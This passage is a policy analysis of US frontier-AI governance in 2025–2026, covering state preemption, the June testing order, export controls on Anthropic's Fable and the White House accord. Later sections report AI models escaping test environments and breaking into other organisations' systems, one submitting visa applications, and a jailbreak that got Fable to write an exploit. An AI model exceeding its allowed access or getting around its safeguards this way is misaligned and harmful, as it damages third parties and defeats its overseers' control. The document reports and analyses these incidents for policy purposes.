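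The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, in exchange, bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still regulate how people use AI, so a law on hiring tools would probably survive, while SB 53 and RAISE would be at risk. The draft also includes some protections that those two laws lack. *US Federal*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, lists mandatory third-party audits, along with reporting duties, whistleblower protection and civil penalties.

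In theory, supporters of frontier safety might gain from this exchange, because auditors could check what California's law only requires companies to describe. The three-year limit also makes the exchange far milder than the moratorium. But states would have given up enacted laws in return for duties that a new federal regulator had yet to put into practice, under an administration that had spent 18 months removing such duties.

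Few groups wanted the trade. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026), from a group of House Democrats, rejected the draft the day it appeared, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported opposition from industry, civil society and unions. By November Trahan had moved to "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state rules and leave stronger ones in place.

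### One rule or fifty

Supporters of a single national rule worry most about cost. A company that sells the same product in every state may have to follow 50 sets of definitions, deadlines and forms, and Trump argued in the December order that this hurts start-ups most. His argument is reasonable for laws like Colorado's, which can apply to any business that uses software to screen applicants. It is much weaker for SB 53 and RAISE, which, like Biden's reporting duty, mainly bind the largest companies.

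The cost also depends on whether the laws conflict or only differ in strictness. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's ordinary 15-day deadline. The laws would conflict if one state required something that another prohibited, or if each used its own tests for the same danger. California's law addresses part of this problem by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that meets the federal standard does not have to comply separately with the state's.

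A better argument for national rules is that the federal government has more of the relevant expertise. Testing whether AI models can help someone build biological or nuclear weapons requires secret knowledge that federal agencies have and states mostly lack. California sends its AI incident reports to an office that otherwise plans for earthquakes and wildfires. National rules are also more democratic in one respect. By Newsom's count, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in California, and the state's rules shape products used in every other state, but its legislators answer only to Californians.

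These are good reasons for Congress to pass a strong law, but not to remove state laws before it does, as the House voted to do in 2025. Until Congress acts, removing state laws would leave no binding rules written for frontier models. States can also learn from each other's mistakes. SB 53 has a lighter design because SB 1047 failed, and Colorado repealed much of its law before enforcing it. Congress would find it harder to correct an error in a national law, especially if that law also stopped states from trying other approaches.

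### Campaign money

Both sides took the argument into elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports candidates who favour one national framework, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to spend on state races.

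Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. The company had also supported SB 53, although the law applies to it. Most of its competitors large enough to be fully covered were on the other side, which weakens the cynical view that an established developer was paying for rules that would burden its competitors.

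Attacking the sponsor of a single state law also warns legislators elsewhere that a similar bill might hurt them politically. Such attacks did not stop the states from legislating in 2026. Democrats won the House that November, so from January 2027 supporters of preemption will need Democratic votes to pass it.

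## Pre-release testing returns, April to August 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking, but did not release it to the public. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to the US government and a few American technology companies and financial institutions so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

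The announcement was awkward for the Trump administration, which had spent more than a year saying that safety rules slowed American companies, because one of those companies was now withholding its own product as too dangerous for general sale. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, and by early May the White House was considering rules on how developers release new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

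### How dangerous Mythos Preview was

Britain's AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview a step up from earlier frontier models, with significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. The institute had already been revising its forecasts. In November 2025 it estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over a year, the two rates give very different results:

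2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. It was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

Many security experts were calmer than the politicians, and some told Insurance Journal that the wider reaction was overblown. Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. On 11 June, the research group Epoch AI assessed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about two skills that people often conflated in the public debate.

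The first skill is writing an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break into a system. Epoch AI found a large improvement in this skill, about seven months ahead of the existing trend and well beyond GPT-5.5. The second skill is finding flaws. Glasswing's members had reported many more flaws than usual, but they had also spent far more on looking for them. An older model with the same budget might have found a good share of them, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase was due to Mythos.

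Better exploit writing is the more worrying of the two for a government, because defenders can often repair a flaw once they know where it is, whereas an attacker needs a working exploit. But the lead was seven months, so on the old trend some model would have reached the same level by about November. The evidence supported a standing procedure for testing such models more than special treatment for Anthropic.

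The White House at first treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently. It reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but applied less scrutiny to OpenAI's somewhat broader access programme for GPT-5.5, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

### The May agreements

Officials first considered using the government's power as a customer. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on a plan that would have required the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments. The week before, the White House's cyber office had held two meetings with companies and trade groups about Mythos and similar models.

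The next day CAISI, the former US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the agreements allow government testers to evaluate models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often supply copies of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS taskforce.

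By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The new agreements extended pre-release testing to three more developers, with Meta the notable exception. On 24 June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models too.

### The signing that Trump called off

A draft executive order would have gone further by setting up a common procedure for companies to voluntarily give their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Officials spent weeks negotiating the text, partly over who would run the tests. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted to run the tests themselves. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts may not have the classified information or advanced hacking expertise that parts of the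 security establishment have. CAISI's arrangements with other agencies partly make up for this, but also make it dependent on them.

Trump's advisers disagreed about how strict the system should be. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him and said the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked him in an open letter to test and approve powerful models before release.

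Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. He called off the ceremony hours before, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives another possible reason, that several of the chief executives he had invited could not come. Both explanations could be true, but the later changes to the text suggest that Trump's objections were more than an excuse.

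David Sacks reportedly helped to change Trump's mind. Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in late March but still attended briefings on the order, and earlier that week he had indicated that he would not oppose it. According to press accounts that Kahn cites, he telephoned Trump on the day of the signing. Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, although Musk's company xAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI 16 days earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the order.

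Politico reported that Sacks feared the voluntary tests would work as a licensing system in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make them compulsory. The first fear had some basis in a draft with a 90-day window. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, 90 days is almost two-thirds of the doubling time, a long time for a developer to wait while competitors catch up. The second fear is harder to answer because test methods and trained staff would be ready for any president who wanted to use them, although that president could also start without them, as Biden did in 2023.

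Republican voters were much less hesitant. In a Future of Life Institute poll released the next day, 79% of them wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, which is reason for some caution about its figures, but the majorities are very large.

### The June 2026 order, step by step

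Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The main reported change was a shorter review window, cut from 90 days to 30, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Thirty days is about a fifth of a 4.7-month doubling time. In the opening section of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump still attributes America's lead to his removal of Biden's rules, but adds that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations" that require agencies to coordinate.

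The order gave officials 60 days to set up a procedure. A model would pass through it roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
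4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.
5. The partners use the model early, mainly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security share the work of designing the benchmark and the framework. The Department of War acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. All three must consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, the latter through NIST's director. CAISI, which had done most of the known testing until then, does not appear by name.

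The text is less clear about the threshold. The three departments are to "determine the threshold" for a covered model, but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult several other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, judging each model against it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both.

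Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its first trusted partners, so the public might get it much later. Many news reports instead described them as a review before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still be within the terms. The order does not specify how long the partners' early access should last.

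The partners could include small organisations. In a separate part of the order, Trump told CISA to make security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", more accessible to state and local authorities and to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organisations cannot afford large security teams. But the order has no criteria for choosing a trusted partner and no procedure for a company that the government turns down.

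Trump also gave the Treasury 30 days to work with the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber director to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which companies can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse's staff are to coordinate the search for flaws so that teams do not duplicate work, confirm that the flaws are real, and decide which to repair first. Without coordination, finding flaws faster can make things worse, because a small software maker may suddenly receive hundreds of reports, and every repair it publishes shows attackers where the old version was weak.

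At the end of the procedure, Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. On paper, this answers Sacks's first fear, because a developer may decline to take part and the section gives officials no power to delay a release, even if they find something alarming. However, this limit applies only to that section and leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged.

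### Compared with the 2023 order

| | The 2023 order | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Computing power used in training | Measured hacking ability |
| Company's duty | Compulsory reports | None; access is voluntary |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and the company's own test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Dangers covered | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, hacking, evasion of human control | Hacking |
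| Agency in charge | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA's director deciding which models qualify |
| What the public can see | The threshold and the duties, though not the companies' reports | The outline of the procedure, but not the benchmark or the threshold |
| Power to block a release | None in the reporting section | None, with an express bar on licensing |

The new trigger is more precise, because a benchmark can identify a small model that is unusually good at hacking. But officials can only measure an ability once there is a model to test. Biden's order gave the government notice of large training runs while they were planned or in progress, and the June order does not replace that early notice.

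Government testers can also learn more from using a model than from reading the developer's account of its tests. The June order therefore offers better evidence than Biden's 2023 order did, but only if the developer agrees to provide it. A company with something to hide can now decline to take part, whereas the 2023 order required it to report.

The largest loss is that the threshold now covers only hacking. A model could be very helpful to someone making a biological weapon, or good at deceiving its overseers, and never come near the threshold. CAISI's separate agreements cover national security risks more broadly, so these dangers have had some testing. But the president's procedure does not cover them, and a developer that has not signed with CAISI has no equivalent invitation to submit a model because of them.

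### Two models withdrawn by letter

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his Commerce Department got a model off the market without a licensing system. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking.

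On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

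Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the method amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the government suspended access to Fable over a capability that criminals could already get from cheaper models.

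In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee, saying that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that CAISI was the part of the department that made such assessments. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are hard to reconcile without CAISI's own findings. A demonstration might still justify a short pause while officials check whether a method works on more dangerous requests, but Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the concern.

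The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable was available to users worldwide again the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

Lutnick attached the decision to promises about future conduct. In a letter that Reuters saw, he wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to DW. Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

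- earlier access for government testers to important new models and their safeguards;
- quick reports to the government about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic had already been doing some of this work for almost two years. The promise of computing power was more unusual, because testing a frontier model thoroughly is expensive and CAISI has a small budget.

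Anthropic also began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much new ability a technique gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on new ability, since weaker models could do the same work. It might score high on discoverability, because asking a model to fix flaws is an obvious thing to try. With such a scale, officials would at least have to say which of these dangers led them to act.

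### Compulsion outside the voluntary scheme

Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's procedure. He was presenting export controls as the penalty for not joining a scheme that the president had called voluntary.

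That threat gave the government's testers some of the bargaining power they had probably lost when the administration turned against regulation. But cooperating with testers did not reliably protect a company. Anthropic had worked with the American government and the British institute to test Fable's safeguards before launch, and still lost access to its market for more than two weeks.

The law is also poorly suited to the danger. It restricts access to a technology by nationality, but a hacker may be a US citizen. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have kept selling Fable to Americans without fixing the weakness in its safeguards. The controls had the effect of a general recall only because the company had no practical way to withdraw the model from foreign nationals alone.

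The procedure also offered little protection against error. The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence it did not need before. Kessler said such letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as licence applications can. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

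Kessler did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". A published rule would have restricted the department more than it restricted most developers, because officials would have had to explain why Fable met the test for withdrawal when other models with the same abilities did not.

### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. They did not plan to publish it (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

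Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the text and sent in edits in late July, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cites. Companies not invited to the August meeting had to rely on leaks.

Axios learned the main terms from people who had attended briefings. The framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. The definition covers more risks than the June order, which mentions only hacking, but it excludes open models, which the order did not. Without the text, it is impossible to tell how this definition fits with the NSA's benchmark.

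Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no one can take them back, so testing before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one. A voluntary American scheme could have covered American developers of open models, though it probably would not have attracted the leading Chinese ones. Leaving open models out spares smaller companies some work. However, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it may also hurt these companies, because customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

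During the review of up to 30 days, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access. Companies often use new models internally for months before selling them, and most release rules don't address the damage a model can do in that time. The limit on employee access does address it, but appears to apply only during the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to launch, so staff may already have been using earlier versions for some time.

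Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply to the product customers will get, and testers do not waste time on faults the developer is about to fix. But if they find a serious problem, they find it when a delay is most expensive. Several offices would share the review, so a company may also not know whose objection it has to take seriously.

### Arguments about the NSA and secrecy

The Federation of American Scientists objects most to having the same NSA official set the standard and decide who meets it, because nobody outside the agency could then catch a mistake. In an article for the federation, Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, assess the models first. Government officials with security clearance would still make the final decision.

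These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would protect the process better from a developer's influence than from government pressure. Adding another assessor would also take up some of the 30 days, though the Federation of American Scientists considers the extra time manageable.

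Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a covered model could be valuable to a bank or a security company, and without criteria a rejected applicant cannot show that it was treated unfairly. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* raised the possibility that the administration would favour its friends. Wiles had said in May, in almost the same words as the headline, that the president did not want to pick winners and losers.

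People who disagree about regulation objected to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work "if only tech companies know what's in" it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had opposed Biden's order, told Semafor that Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had called the June order imperfect but "a step in the right direction". In August, Londoño (2026) criticised the decision not to publish the framework.

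Thierer called the system a "de facto licensing regime", as Sacks had feared in May. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) made the point more carefully in June, noting that the order disclaims any licensing power but sets up review windows, a class of trusted partners and a clearinghouse, which companies might come to treat as requirements. Kessler's testimony in July made that more likely, because a company will feel free to refuse a voluntary test only if it believes the government won't punish it in other ways.

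The administration defended the order as balanced. IAPP reports that spokeswoman Liz Huston called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". There are good arguments for some of the order's choices. The NSA employs some of the government's best hackers, who can judge whether a model's exploit would work against a real target. A voluntary scheme could also start within two months, while Congress had failed for years to pass a law on frontier models.

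A secret benchmark has a practical justification too. Like CAISI's private tests, it keeps developers from training their models on the tasks, and it avoids showing attackers which weaknesses worry the government most. Officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish the rules on who can take part, how long a review lasts and what happens to a company's confidential data.

The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. The secrecy may reduce participation, since companies are less likely to accept terms they have not seen. Test results were not public either, because the White House had told CAISI to stop releasing reports on advanced models, according to Mahasenan (2026) in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*. In August, officials told companies that they would hold a public event about the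 framework later that month. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished.

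## Who checks the companies, June to December 2026

Several federal offices share the testing of new models under the voluntary framework of August 2026. CAISI, which had done most of the known testing until then, changed leaders repeatedly that year and lost permission to publish its results.

### A testing centre without a permanent head

CAISI's new director started in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and lost the job within days. The successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Since then the head of NIST has also been acting director. The centre probably had more work than ever when it most lacked leadership, because between April and August it signed testing agreements with three more developers and examined the safeguards of Fable 5.

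Eight days after Trump signed the June order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. The instruction evidently did not cover Chinese models at first, because in July the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with the British institute, one of Kimi K3. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

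Without the centre's reports, the public learns about an American model mainly from the company that sells it or from testers in Britain. There is a case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of which model writes the best exploits would help criminals choose a tool and could show a foreign government where American models are weak. But the 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 gave scores and methods without instructions for an attack, and developers publish similar figures in their own system cards.

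The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Congress gave it the same amount in 2024, when it had agreements with two developers. It now has agreements with five, and it also evaluates Chinese models and helps the government's purchasing agency. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, which is ten times the centre's yearly budget.

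By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Developers have reason to want a competent federal tester. In June Anthropic lost its market for Fable for more than two weeks over a demonstration that, according to Anthropic, much weaker models could match. A larger centre might have established that before the Commerce Department sent its letter.

In the autumn the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order covers official communications and does not change existing laws, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the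 order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

Trump complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the change as part of an effort to counter a public backlash against AI and data centres. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents preferred the old term and 9% the new one. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but the order also applies it to software as ordinary as a spam filter.

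Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials would report to a White House office under a new informal arrangement. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do this work. Others thought that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

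The critics have the better argument, although the centre was not very independent before. The administration could already stop the centre from publishing when it answered only to the Commerce Department. An informal reporting line adds the risk that a political office will see a draft finding and ask for changes, and outsiders cannot notice changes to reports they never see. Closeness to the White House might help the centre's experts reach the people who decide what happens to a model, but it is less likely to solve the money problem, because Congress sets the budget.

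### Models that left their tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the models had reached the internet from Anthropic's test environments. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond their test environments. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

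Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found faults in both the set-up and the models. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the developers intended, but found no attempt at concealment.

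These were cybersecurity tests, which are supposed to measure what a model could do to a real target without putting one at risk. As models improve, testers need harder and more realistic exercises, and a mistake in isolating the model becomes more dangerous. The August framework's high-security environment covers only the government's review, not the developer's earlier tests.

The public also depended on the companies to disclose what had happened, because a break-in that injures nobody can fall outside California's reporting rules.

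### The accord of 29 September

Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for a White House lunch about AI risks on 29 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him that day: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later White House statements list SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, although it had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

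The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. The companies committed to four layers of control, and on 3 December they and the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on dates. The table combines the accord's terms with the dates from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
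|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems | Plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an assessment |
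| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | Companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer brings back loss of human control, a subject that the administration had largely dropped. Lutnick's June 2025 list of CAISI's tasks did not include it, and the June 2026 order measures only hacking ability. The accord also covers a model's behavior during training, which a test shortly before release can miss.

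The third layer is narrower than the word "auditor" suggests. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the requirement, which is that the auditor must assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer builds a monitor to catch half of a model's attempts to reach the internet, and it catches half, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended even though the other attempts succeed.

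Listed companies in the United States also hire and pay their own financial auditors, but the law requires those audits, and the accounting rules come from outside the company. Under the accord, each company can write its own minimum standards, and it must hire the auditor a month before the standards are due.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices, so the criteria may become more uniform. Hiring auditors early could help, since they are good at noticing when the description of a control they have to check is vague. Most companies disclosed the problem only that summer, so it is too soon to expect settled standards. But the board meeting due by the end of January is supposed to review compliance with the accord, and an auditor may have had only four weeks to work by then.

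### What "morally binding" means in law

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which leaves a company legally free to break it. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and an agency cannot fine a company for failing a moral duty. A contract would need signs that both sides meant to create obligations a court could enforce, and Trump's description suggests they did not.

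A broken promise could still have legal consequences under other laws. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could treat the statement as deception. A company that sells shares could also break the law by misleading investors. California requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that wrote the accord's controls into its California framework would be legally required to follow them, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. None of these laws would require a company to hire an auditor.

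The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu describes Sacks as a Trump AI adviser, although he had left his formal post in March.

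The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies keep their promises. The Super Intelligence Force is the obvious candidate for the job. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and his role continues the shift of AI testing towards the security agencies.

In October the task force went beyond the accord and told companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue" behaviour by their products, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The cause, according to a State Department spokesman, was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing. California's law would probably not cover such an incident, so the instruction fills a gap. But the task force cannot compel private companies to comply unless an existing law gives it the authority, as the Defense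 Production Act did for Biden's reporting requirement.

Two days after that report, the task force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter. It also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
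- biosecurity and other technology that has both peaceful and harmful uses;
- control of models and accountability for them.

The task force has 120 days for its work. If that period began with the meeting, it ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' minimum standards are due. Its members will therefore have little evidence of how the accord works when they have to advise on what should follow it.

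### Self-policing and the record so far

Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The best evidence for his view is that both OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed their work, even though the delays put them at some disadvantage.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures address the kind of failure that led to the summer's break-ins. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release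 of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

Anthropic acted later and, by its own account, not in response to an incident. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

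Neither company was following a government order, and OpenAI's pauses began before the accord existed. A supporter of self-regulation can fairly say that the companies acted faster than any legislature would have. They know their own systems best and can stop a training run the same day.

But OpenAI paused in September after it noticed a failure, so the pause is weaker evidence that the company can prevent one. On the day Trump signed the accord, as Basu notes, The New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the break-ins and that executives had dismissed them. If that is right, the company had the information it needed and did not act on it in time. An internal team under the accord might send the same warnings to the same executives. The board committee could help if it receives the reports directly and its members are willing to overrule management.

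A pause at one company, however sincere its managers, also does little to slow the rest of the field. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay is at least 42 days, so each day gained takes at least 14 days of delayed training. The estimate doesn't include the main benefit Amodei was seeking, time to make Anthropic's own model safer.

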